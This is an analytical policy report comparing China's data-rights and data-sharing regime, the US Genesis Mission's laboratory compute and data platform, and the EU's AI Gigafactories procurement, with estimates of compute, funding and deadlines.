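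### Three rights in place of one owner

In December 2022 the Central Committee and the State Council issued 20 policy points known as the "data twenty measures". They address the problem of assigning rights to a dataset, which several parties usually help to create. When someone takes a taxi, for example, the taxi company and an app both record data about the passenger and the driver. If one party owned the data outright, it could stop the others from using it, but if none had any rights, nobody could safely sell it.

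The measures separate three rights that different organisations can hold over the same data, and leave aside the question of who owns it. The English terms below come from *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council* (2023), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

- The right to hold data resources covers keeping the data and controlling access to it.
- The right to process and use data covers cleaning it, analysing it or training a model on it.
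- The right to operate data products covers selling or licensing what someone has made from it.

A taxi company could therefore keep its trip records but let a software firm analyse them and sell traffic forecasts. The USCC compares this to urban land in China, which the state owns but leases to users who can transfer their leases.

The rules also depend on where the data came from. Companies can earn income from data they collect in the course of business. Anyone using personal data must keep to the uses the person agreed to, and the measures rule out blanket consent. Public bodies can offer data free for public welfare uses, subject to conditions, or charge industry for it at government-guided prices.

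Much of the document consists of instructions for officials to "explore" arrangements, so companies still had to work out what rights they had. In July 2026 the NDA issued trial guidelines for a register of data property rights, in which authorised reviewers check how an applicant collected or processed the data before confirming the applicant's rights. The intellectual property office runs a separate register for processed datasets that show commercial value and intellectual effort, according to China IPR's *Data as Intellectual Property* (2026). Courts treat its certificates as preliminary evidence, which helps a company in a dispute but doesn't settle it. China still has no clear law on data ownership, and USCC notes that companies can't be sure their rights will last.

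### Four ways to share data

| Channel | Who supplies the data | Who may use it | Who receives payment | Where the data stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchange | Companies and public bodies | Registered buyers | The seller | The buyer gets a copy, or sends queries to the seller's system |
| Licensed public data | Government departments and public services | The licensed operator and its customers | The operator or public body, at guided prices | Raw data stay with the public body |
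| Trusted data space | Member organisations | Other members, for agreed purposes | Members, under terms they agree | With each supplier or in a controlled shared system |
| High-quality dataset | Companies, research bodies and public agencies | The builder, and others by purchase, exchange or open release | The builder and its suppliers, if anyone pays | Mostly with the builder, with an entry in a national catalogue |

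Data exchanges are state-supervised marketplaces where sellers can offer a fixed copy of a dataset or a connection that answers queries with current data. As of 2023, government agencies and state-owned companies supplied most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange, the country's oldest. Exchanges also register rights to the data their sellers list, according to Conventus Law.

Licensing is meant for public data that is too sensitive or too valuable to put online. Under the measures, raw records should stay where they are, and users should receive models, results of checks or other products made from them. Some local governments give one firm exclusive rights to develop these products. Exclusivity gives the firm a reason to invest but could also let it charge monopoly prices for data the public paid to collect, and central officials have moved cautiously because of that risk. Local and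 provincial governments also publish data openly, and by 2025 they had put 478,205 datasets on 257 platforms. That is more datasets than the US government's site offers, but 85% of the data on such platforms was incomplete in 2023.

A trusted data space is a shared system in which members agree on who can use which data and how. The NDA wants more than 100 of them by 2028, Zheng reported in the South China Morning Post. The first pilots began in 2025 and cover 13 cities, 22 industries and 28 companies, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *我国首批可信数据空间创新发展试点取得阶段性进展* (2026). That makes 63 spaces if each city, industry and company has its own.

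The fourth channel, high-quality datasets, is the most closely tied to AI. Officials define these as datasets that developers can use directly for training and that improve a model's performance. Under a June 2026 plan, ministries, local governments and companies are to build them in 19 sectors and five newer fields such as robotics and self-driving cars (Hoffman, *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, 2026). An April draft encouraged data holders to exchange their data for other data or for models (translated in CSET, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets*, 2026). It also urged government departments, state-owned companies and AI developers to budget for data purchases, since few organisations are used to paying for data.

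### From a Shanghai station to a model developer

Travel records from Hongqiao, a transport hub in Shanghai, are an example of how a public dataset might reach a developer. More than 1.1 million passengers pass through the hub each day by metro, bus, taxi, train and plane, and their records were previously kept in separate systems. Shanghai has brought them together in a city-wide trusted data space. A phone app now shows travellers nearby metro services, bus routes and taxi queues in real time. Shen Ke, chief data officer of Shanghai Data Group, told CCTV that suppliers can see who used their data, how and in what setting.

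If a carmaker wanted to train a self-driving system on the same records, the transport operators would have to approve that use and deal with any personal information. The carmaker would then run its training software inside the space and take the resulting model, while the operators kept the records. The space would log the job, and the carmaker would pay on agreed terms. The NDA launched a second round of pilots in November 2026, which will test charging by tokens processed or by results, according to CCTV's *国家数据局：开展新一批可信数据空间创新发展试点* (2026).

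Choi gives training self-driving AI as one possible use of city traffic data. But at Hongqiao, CCTV describes the data being used for the travel app, so the carmaker's part of the route still shows only what the rules allow.

### How much data changes hands

The NDA estimated that China's data market passed 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) in 2024 and that trading on exchanges had doubled in a year, according to *China's Data Market Transaction Volume Grew by Over 30% Year-on-Year Last Year* (2025). USCC reports that exchanges handled or registered about 20% of transactions in 2024, up from under 5% in 2021.

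If the 20% refers to value, exchange trading came to about 32 billion yuan in 2024 and about 16 billion in 2023. The exchanges in Shenzhen, Guiyang, Beijing and Shanghai reported a combined total of about 10 billion yuan in 2023. Some of the difference will be trade on smaller exchanges, and some may be private deals that the parties only registered with an exchange. Fu and Zheng (2025), in *Why Have "On-Exchange" Data Trading Institutions Performed Poorly?*, found little genuine trading and reported that some exchanges padded their figures or moved deals in from elsewhere. The 20% is probably an upper limit.

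News coverage often cites a much larger number, the value of China's data industry. Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trln yuan amid AI boom* (2026) puts it at 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but that total includes software, AI applications and token services.

Officials counted 35,000 high-quality datasets totaling 400 petabytes in June 2025, and more than 126,000 totaling 1,815 petabytes in August 2026. All the text in a frontier training run, as estimated earlier, would take up only about 0.6 petabytes, so most of the official volume is almost certainly images, video, sensor readings and scientific data. Volume is a poor guide to value, since an hour of factory video takes up far more space than a set of expert medical answers.

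It is harder to find out what developers have done with all this. CCTV reports that the first data-space pilots led to 457 high-quality datasets and 136 AI models for particular industries, but it doesn't name the models. Li Rong (2025), in the *Guiyang Daily*, describes several models shown at a data expo in August 2025, including one for lunar science, an assistant for staff at the Bank of Guizhou, and Golden Egg AI, which advises egg farmers. An embroidery platform has the clearest link to a dataset. Its makers worked directly with 100 recognised heirs of the craft and 500 embroiderers to collect 5,000 patterns and stitches of the Miao people. Li doesn't connect any of these models to an exchange or a data space.

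### Why companies avoid the exchanges

Buyers can't judge a dataset without examining it, and by then they may have learned what they needed. Few comparable sales exist to help them set a price. Under accounting rules in force since January 2024, companies first value data at what it cost to produce, which may be far from what it can earn. Zhitong Finance (2025) reports that a draft policy of December 2025 encouraged exchanges to file contracts and traders to disclose prices, so that others could refer to them.

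Sellers worry about liability. China restricts "important" and "core" data, but the categories differ by industry and can be unclear. A company may also be unsure whether it has the right to sell data about its customers. Exchanges now offer legal reviews, and the property register should help clarify rights, but officials could still decide later that registered data is sensitive.

Buyers and sellers both have reasons to distrust the exchanges. Buyers find that many listed datasets are duplicates or of low quality. Large private technology companies regard their data as a competitive advantage and have been wary of state-run exchanges since the crackdown on their industry that began in 2020. Zhang and Tian (2026) argue that big platforms get more from using data in their own businesses, where they can check its quality and control its use, than from selling it. If so, better exchanges would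 attract some trade, but the most valuable commercial data would stay inside the companies that hold it. Fu and Zheng point out that firms often share data as part of other business, which gives them little reason to list it separately.

Local governments made matters worse by competing to open exchanges. By the end of 2025 there were more than 50, which split a small market into many smaller ones. Officials now limit new exchanges and merge existing ones where appropriate, according to Hou and Shi (2026). In May 2024, 24 exchanges agreed to align their product names, procedures and security measures. Policy opinions issued in February 2026 extended support to data intermediaries other than exchanges and encouraged them to work with AI companies to build datasets and provide model training, according to Huang's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局等部門：支持數據流通服務機構加強與AI企業等合作*.

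Chen Hongmin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University thinks trading volume is the wrong target at this stage. In *数据产业的培育，需要一场"能力建设长跑"* (2026), he argues that owners first use a new factor of production themselves, then share it with partners, and only later trade it in an open market. Most Chinese data is still at the first stage. The appliance maker Midea, for example, has saved 700 million yuan by using AI across its own business. Chen also reports that more than 60% of entries in a national data competition used arrangements such as exchanging data for orders or services. Such barter avoids the need to price the data, and statistics from data exchanges may not include it.

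A serious problem with turning data into a financial asset is that local governments' financing companies have used it to get around debt limits. The new accounting rules let companies list data on their balance sheets, and some borrowed against it before many buyers had found a use for the data. Securities described as backed by data reached 20 billion yuan by May 2026, although issuers planned to repay most of them from income that didn't come from the data. In June the authorities stopped approving new ones because of the financing companies' use of them.

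### Factory models and frontier models

Most of this effort is aimed at industrial AI. The government's plan for 2024 to 2026 proposed using shared data to train large models for particular sectors, according to CSET's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*. For the leading general models, computing power is a more obvious constraint than data. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, on 36 trillion tokens with about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, according to the USCC paper *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026). Grok 4 took about 33 times as much compute.

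The access rules also suit small models better than large ones. Frontier developers mix their pretraining data and feed it through one large cluster, which is hard to do if each dataset has to stay in a separate controlled system. China's technical standards rate general-knowledge datasets, drawn from encyclopaedias and websites, as low in sensitivity, so those can move more freely, but developers can already get most of that material themselves. Records from inside organisations would add something new, but the standards rate them as highly sensitive, so they are the hardest to move.

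State-backed data could still help frontier developers with later stages of training. The April 2026 draft included datasets for reinforcement learning, long reasoning and AI agents, and proposed a certification system for experts who label data. Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people in data labelling, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). If specialists write hard problems and check the answers, a modest dataset could be more useful to these developers than petabytes of sensor logs. The draft also proposed widening fair use under copyright, which could help pretraining more than any data exchange.

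Robotics may benefit most, because robots need records of physical movement that the web doesn't supply. China has opened state-funded centres where people demonstrate tasks for robots to learn. Luong argues that AI in Chinese factories will produce data that improves the next models, and that American chip controls do little to stop this cycle. China's large manufacturing base makes the argument plausible. But the advantage will depend on whether factories share their data, and private companies' reluctance to share is the main weakness of the whole programme.

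### What officials can see and control

The same system gives officials a partial record of who has data and what they do with it. Exchanges verify traders and log transactions, and applicants for property rights must show where their data came from. A national dataset platform, in trials since April 2026, lets data authorities monitor what others are building. Hoffman describes the aim as data that is physically distributed but logically centralised, meaning that the files stay in many places but officials can search and manage them through common catalogues.

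The state can often read the files themselves as well as the catalogue entries. According to Hoffman, the Data Security Law requires exchanges to give data to the police and state security agencies on demand. The twenty measures direct agencies to respect limits on how they use company data. In testimony to the USCC, Cory (2026) argues that China's data laws put growing obligations on private firms while leaving the state maximum discretion.

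Officials can also shape what goes into a model. The standards for high-quality datasets require a "correct" viewpoint and exclude content that violates "socialist core values", so developers who train on approved datasets are using material that has already been screened for its politics.

These controls give officials the most power over specialised models that depend on public records. If a company wanted to train a diagnostic model on hospital data, officials could learn its purpose in advance, set conditions or refuse access. They give officials much less power over a developer that trains on web text and its own data. Officials could not learn from the registers that such a developer had begun a large training run, and they could not tell from a list of datasets what the finished model could do.

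## The United States: joining the national laboratories' computers and data

The main American programme, the Genesis Mission, builds on equipment and data that the government already has. The Department of Energy (DOE) oversees 17 national laboratories, many of which grew out of the atomic bomb project of the Second World War. They have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, decades of experimental data, and instruments too large for most universities to build. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the department to connect these resources into one system and use AI with it to speed up research.

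Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order is more modest than proposals for an AI Manhattan Project that would put frontier development itself under state control. It directs the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform to provide supercomputers and secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, and equipment for experiments that AI can direct. The order provides no money, and much of it applies only as far as Congress funds it.

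When DOE launched the mission, it said the effort would double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. This is the mission's best-known goal, though it isn't in the order. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, applies the goal to everything the country spends on research and development, about $1 trillion a year, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

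Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year. Checking that growth requires agreement on what to count, because papers, patents and working reactors would produce different results. In October 2026 DOE launched an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the goal.

### One login for 17 laboratories

The laboratories already share a fast network, ESnet, which also reaches 28 user facilities (supercomputers and large instruments that outside scientists can apply to use). But the sites have dozens of different login systems and interfaces, as ESnet's director Inder Monga explains in Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026).

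The American Science Cloud, which DOE launched in October 2025, is the part of the platform that deals with this problem for unclassified research. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes a design that "federates rather than centralizes". Each laboratory keeps its own machines and data instead of moving them to a new data centre. Jobs can run close to the instruments that produce the measurements, under common rules about identity and access.

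Some of the basic parts worked by May 2026. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) listed a login, a central register for DOE data, tools for moving files, and a way to send jobs remotely to the department's three main computing centres. Only people at DOE laboratories could log in.

A login gives users access only to the computing resources that a facility has allocated to their accounts, according to the American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*. China's planners, by contrast, want a scheduler to find each customer a machine. So far the American system mainly saves scientists from managing a separate account at each facility where they have already won computing time, although its designers intend some services to spread work across several sites.

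The platform also has a Model Access Gateway that lets scientists use commercial frontier models as well as open models that the laboratories run themselves. Users pick a model, generate an access key and start work without going through procurement. The gateway may be the most useful part of the platform in the short run, because it needs neither new machines nor clean data.

The laboratories organise data in the same federated way. Each one still curates its own datasets and decides who may use them (Grisham, 2026, in *DOE Data Days 2026*). Its staff attach metadata that software can search, so that others can find a dataset easily, and a "data card" explains the dataset's background and structure. For the best datasets, people who know the data also write a longer datasheet on its limits and intended use, including details never written down before. By November 2026 teams had brought hundreds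 of datasets up to standard, and Gil said that a huge amount of work remained.

Researchers can use this data to train surrogate models. A detailed simulation of a fusion reactor can take days or even months. A surrogate model, which is a neural network trained on the results of many such simulations, predicts the result of a new one thousands of times faster, as Gil explains in POWER's *The Genesis Mission*. An engineer can then try many reactor designs and run the full simulation only on the best of them.

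The platform's builders have much larger plans. In an April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the Department of Energy promises a way to train scientific models with up to a trillion parameters and to serve "trillions of tokens per minute" to its scientists. Even one trillion a minute would be about ten times the rate at which all of China was processing tokens in March 2026, so the token figure is hard to take literally.

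Open, restricted and classified work will run in separate environments. Keeping them apart is harder when AI does the searching. Grisham's list of unsolved problems includes the "mosaic effect", where combining harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive, and the question of whether an AI agent should have the same access as the person who started it.

### An X-ray experiment, from beam to result

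The SYNAPS-I project illustrates how the parts should fit together. It brings AI to synchrotrons (ring-shaped accelerators that produce intense X-rays) and neutron sources. Scientists use both to see inside materials. Suppose a team puts a battery in the beam to study why it fails, and the detector records far more images than the team can analyse during its visit. At present, the team may take the data home and work on it for months.

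With the platform, ESnet would carry the images to a supercomputer while the experiment is still running. A model trained on earlier images from several laboratories would analyse the new ones, and the team, or an AI agent acting for it, would use the result to choose the next measurement. The images would also go into the shared catalogue.

Berkeley Lab expects analysis time to fall from months to almost nothing. This forecast covers only one stage of the research. Faster analysis can't add hours to the synchrotron's schedule, but it should help teams waste less of their time on the machine.

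Brookhaven National Laboratory's Grid FM model imitates the calculations that show how power flows through an electricity grid. Gil says it can speed them up by a factor of 100, which could let planners compare many more routes for new lines. The speedup doesn't show how accurate the model's answers are, or how much sooner anyone will build a line. DOE has many figures like this, but no measured gain in scientific output from the platform as a whole.

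### Machines that companies pay for

DOE used to buy its supercomputers. For Genesis, it has started making deals in which companies supply the hardware and the laboratories house it. In the deal with the chip maker AMD, DOE hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power, according to an official quoted in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), a Reuters report.

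The first machine in that deal is Lux, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, with about 10,000 AMD accelerators. Oak Ridge leases and operates it, and provides data, space, power and cooling, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). The laboratory planned to have it running by July 2026. A second machine, Discovery, should start operating in 2029.

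Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has a larger deal with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. It covers two supercomputers, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

The arrangement gets machines into the laboratories sooner than a normal purchase would, and it gives the companies sites with power and cooling, which are both scarce. The benefit to scientists depends on how the partners divide the computing time. The official's description of the AMD deal gives no split, and DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* mentions only that Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases". Half of Solstice would give researchers 1.2 million GPU-hours a day,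 which is a large amount for science. A tenth would still be useful, but Solstice would then be more fairly described as a commercial data centre on government land.

By November 2026, companies had also promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Microsoft's share includes $40 million of cloud and AI credits over three years (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). If researchers spent all of the credits on GPUs at $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, they could buy 11 to 16 million GPU-hours, compared with the 240 million needed for the 100,000-chip training run in the first section.

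### What four zettaFLOPS means

According to a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, DOE's supercomputers have a total capacity of more than 4 zettaFLOPS and run on about 230 megawatts of power. A zettaFLOPS is 1,000 exaFLOPS, or 10^21 operations per second. Reaching 4 zettaFLOPS at the H100's 16-bit speed would take 4 million H100s, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but 230 megawatts can run only about 150,000 H100s.

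The explanation is in the slide's footnote, which reads "Low precision FLOPs". Lux, Equinox and Solstice will together have 120,000 accelerators. If each is two and a half times as fast as an H100, they add up to 0.3 zettaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic. Moving to 4-bit arithmetic roughly quadruples the rating, and chip makers often double it again for a mode that skips zeros. The same three machines then come to 2.4 zettaFLOPS. The rest presumably comes from DOE's other machines, including some that are not yet running.

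Four-bit arithmetic is good enough for running many trained models, but developers usually train at higher precision, and physicists need 64-bit arithmetic for most simulations. El Capitan, DOE's fastest machine in 2025, is rated at 16.7 exaFLOPS for AI work, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD, HPE to build two new supercomputers for the Energy Department* (2025). That is nearly ten times its 64-bit speed. Even at its AI rating, it would take about 240 El Capitans to reach 4 zettaFLOPS.

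Solstice is a better machine to compare with private sites. On the same assumption about chip speed, it is equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or a seventh of OpenAI's computing power in December 2025. The whole machine could perform 8.6×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, which is close to the estimates for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, Solstice could do about 13 training runs of that size a month, while the largest private data centre could already do more than 20 a month at the end of 2025.

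So a government laboratory will host a machine, Solstice, that could carry out a training run on the scale of the largest in 2026. To do that, DOE would have to give one team every chip for over three months and turn away its scientists and commercial partners. Each year of delay would also leave Solstice further behind the largest runs.

### Checking the deadlines

The order set a series of deadlines, counted in days from 24 November 2025.

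| Deadline | Task | What DOE did |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the White House at least 20 research challenges, for expansion within another 30 days | Published 26 challenges on 12 February |
| 22 February | Identify available computing resources | Presented a timeline of machines and 17 infrastructure partners in March |
| 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely | Still had a group working on cybersecurity and user vetting in March |
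| 22 July | Review laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | Announced four robotics test projects in October |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |

DOE met the dates for the challenges (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*) and the demonstration. The security work is the clearest sign of slippage, because Grisham still listed data-use agreements and security standards as major obstacles in May. The robotics projects, worth $30 million over three years (Department of Energy, 2026, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*), are a next step and don't show whether the review was on time.

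The demonstration is harder to judge. Officials played a video to a full room in Washington after several delays, and some of the audience were disappointed it wasn't live, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video showed the gateway and a scientific workflow combining several tools. The director of Savannah River National Laboratory said his staff looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". Since the order required the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, DOE can say it met the deadline a month early. But in July the platform was still a prototype that some science teams were trying out.

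DOE also announced 278 research awards that day, and the number of projects had reached 297 by October. Gil says more than 5,000 teams applied, so about 6% succeeded. Most awards are first-phase grants of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. Winners must show that AI gives them a real advantage before they can compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years. This is a sensible way to spend public money on uncertain ideas, but it means few results were due in the mission's first year.

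Some outsiders think DOE is attempting too much. In *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Washington think tank IFP urged the department to choose fewer than 26 priorities and to decide whether the platform is mainly for general science or for the challenges. The list of priorities later grew to 33.

### New money and old

Press releases about Genesis contain many large sums, and adding them up would count some money twice.

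| Announcement | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Budget act of 2025 | $150 million | Congress, before the order |
| December 2025 awards | $320 million | The same act and other existing DOE funds |
| March 2026 call for proposals | $293 million | DOE research budgets |
| July 2026 expansion | Over $5 billion | Other federal agencies, partly from 2027 budgets |
| Partner commitments by November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Companies and other partners, largely in computing and services |
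| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | A transfer within DOE, which both chambers of Congress rejected |

Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing on his own website, argues that the mission began with no additional funding and that DOE has been "recoloring" its existing budget. Of the $320 million, $79 million went to a long-running scientific computing programme, $16 million to an established fusion experiment and only $40 million to the American Science Cloud. As he understands it, DOE took the $293 million from its offices' research budgets and then made the same offices compete for it.

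*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has disputed claims that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. But the department's own documents support much of Lockwood's account. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) says the December awards came from existing appropriations. For 2027, the White House wanted to move $1.2 billion from the Office of Science to a new office for AI and quantum computing, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. The Office of Science would have received 13% less than in 2026.

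Relabelled money can still change what scientists do. A physicist who has to compete for a Genesis grant will put AI in the proposal and look for a company to join the project. But a transfer helps the country's total research effort only if the new projects are better than the ones they replace.

The $5 billion from other agencies is also a mixture of research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of these would probably have existed without the mission. The total includes over $200 million from the Defense Department for 2026 and more than $1.3 billion for 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

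The clearest addition is what the companies have promised, but they are contributing their own products, so the stated value depends on the prices they set. Congress could change this. In November 2026 a Senate draft proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, while the House bill included no money for the new AI office. DOE was then running on a temporary extension of its 2026 budget that expires on 11 December.

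### The National AI Research Resource

University researchers outside the laboratories have a separate, much smaller programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with other agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Academics submit proposals, and those who succeed get time on public supercomputers or credits from the companies.

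CSET researchers estimated in 2024 that the pilot had started with computing power equal to about 5,000 H100s, or one-fiftieth of Solstice's. By August 2025 it had supported more than 400 research teams. If they had all worked at once, each would have had the equivalent of about a dozen H100s. That is enough to study a small model or adapt an existing one, but far too little to reproduce a commercial model.

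A federal task force proposed a full version in 2023, at $2.6 billion over six years. Congress had not funded it by August 2025, when NSF sought an organisation to run a permanent operations centre with up to $35 million over five years. That is at most $7 million a year, which covers staff and coordination but hardly any hardware.

The larger sums have since gone to Genesis. NSF itself is putting over $400 million into 20 test beds for Genesis experiments and $100 million into AI-ready datasets. Universities can benefit, since the first 278 Genesis awards involved 342 institutions. Winners get access to the platform, but they have to work on the government's list of challenges. Researchers who want to examine a commercial model for bias or test a new training method fit more easily into the NSF pilot. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's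 $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should not replace the work of other science agencies.

### Faster science, and terms for partners

Genesis is much more likely to speed up the use of frontier models in science than the development of those models. Most of the help goes from companies to laboratories. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the first partners, and scientists use commercial models through the gateway. But the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* says that researchers will use Equinox and Solstice to train "new frontier models" for open science. The planned scientific models could be the best in their fields without being near the general frontier, and the size of the awards suggests that most teams will build something far smaller.

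Developers could still gain indirectly. They may get some of the computing time on shared machines. Scientists will also give developers' models hard problems with answers that experiments can check, the kind of material reinforcement learning needs. Grisham's team wants the platform to store its AI agents' reasoning and results and use them to improve models. If companies are allowed to train on those records, Genesis could help frontier AI development more than one would expect from its budget.

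That depends on contracts, so the order tells the energy secretary to write standard agreements on data use and model sharing, and policies on who owns inventions from AI-directed experiments. He must also set uniform cybersecurity and data-handling rules for outside partners, make them comply with classification, privacy and export-control law, and vet everyone who asks for access. Under the research awards, teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). Lockwood adds that companies joining a proposal had to sign legally binding letters of commitment, whereas earlier programmes had asked only for letters of support.

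Once in force, the rules should give DOE real control over its own data and machines, letting it refuse a user, keep a dataset inside a secure system, or cut off a project that breaks its agreement. The American Science Cloud also has a long-term plan for a national computing reserve that could supply extra capacity in a crisis. This would give the government priority use of some machines without requisitioning them. None of this applies to the models that partner companies train at their own sites, and the government's 2026 review of such models before release is a separate arrangement.

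## The European Union: buying computing time to get large sites built

Like the American laboratories, the European Union wants companies to pay for most of its next AI machines. DOE offers its partners sites with power and cooling. The Union and its member states will instead promise to buy computing time from up to seven very large data centres, called AI Gigafactories, before anyone has built them.

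### From AI Factories to Gigafactories

The Union buys its supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body in Luxembourg that shares the cost with participating countries. The European Commission, 38 states and three private members sit on its board, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* slides (2026). The Union can contribute up to €4.1 billion, and the states must at least match what it pays.

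EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 12 supercomputers deployed so far. The 12 include Alice Recoque in France, which won't arrive until 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). JUPITER in Germany is the most powerful existing machine for AI, with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s.

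An AI Factory combines a public supercomputer with free help for start-ups and smaller companies. EuroHPC JU oversees 19 of them in 16 countries, plus 13 smaller outposts called antennas, at a cost of €2.6 billion. A policy brief for two German think tanks puts the size of an AI Factory at up to 25,000 H100-equivalents (Sieker, 2025), but only JUPITER comes close to that today.

The July 2026 announcement describes the AI Factories' machines, centres and support services, but does not name any model trained on them. The recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describe the best AI Factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models". By the formula in the first section, all of JUPITER could perform about 8×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twelfth of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2026.

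The regulation, in force since January 2026, lets EuroHPC JU support sites with at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best AI Factory. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies will build and run these sites as businesses.

### Why a promised purchase helps

Under the regulation, the Union can either pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and own that share for at least five years, or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Either way, one or more states must at least match the Union's share, and the consortium pays for everything else, including electricity and staff. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call opened, bidders would choose between the two options, but the call of 30 July 2026 offers only the purchase of computing time.

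Suppose a consortium plans a site that will open with the equivalent of 40,000 H100s. Before earning anything, it has to spend more than a billion euros on chips that lose value quickly. Its lenders will worry that too few customers will come. If the Union and a member state have already agreed to buy €400 million of computing time over five years, the lenders can count on the site receiving about €80 million a year whatever happens to the market. They may then lend more or charge less interest. The Commission calls the public buyer an "anchor customer", a term from shopping centres, where one large tenant makes a project easier to finance.

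A grant could also help the consortium raise money, but the public would lose the grant money if the site opened late or never found users. Under the purchase contract, the site has up to 18 months to open and must pass a technical audit before payments start. The draft terms from June let the operator bill each quarter for computing hours already delivered.

Public ownership, as in the AI Factories, would let officials choose all the users but would leave the state with an ageing machine. In a Gigafactory, the consortium owns the machine and sells the computing time that the public sector has not bought.

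The public buyers still risk paying for hours that their researchers don't use, at a price agreed years earlier. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) partly deal with this by requiring that prices for later hardware, adjusted for speed, start no higher than in the original bid, though another clause allows adjustments for inflation and chip costs.

How much computing the public gets also depends on the price. At €2 per GPU-hour, €400 million buys 200 million GPU-hours, or 11% of what 40,000 chips could supply in five years. Bidders compete partly on price, so the public share could be larger. But even if officials could use all 200 million hours for one training run, that run would reach only 2.9×10^26 FLOP.

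### Ten billion euros, mostly unsecured

The Commission expects up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The call has two categories, or lots, with different minimum sizes. Chip numbers in the table are H100-equivalents. The training figures assume one run uses the whole site for 100 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed.

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
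|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Public purchases in the first phase, per site | €200 million | €400 million |
| Further purchases after expansion, per site | Up to €800 million | Up to €1.6 billion |
| Training compute at opening | 8.6×10^25 FLOP | 1.4×10^26 FLOP |
| Training compute after expansion | 2.6×10^26 FLOP | 3.5×10^26 FLOP |

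The first phase adds up to €2 billion, half from the Union and half from the states. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which member states have not yet agreed on. A bank can therefore treat only about a fifth of the advertised public money as likely income.

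The 17% limit also means a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment alone to receive the full €2 billion. The Spanish project, described below, has a total budget of around €5 billion, so it could not receive the full amount unless its budget grew.

The tender's limit on public money takes into account storage, networking, racks, dedicated cooling and software as well as chips. It leaves out the building and the running costs, so public purchases will cover well under a third of what a site costs over its life. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a complaint that public money covers only the chips, which is too narrow a description.

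### What one site could train

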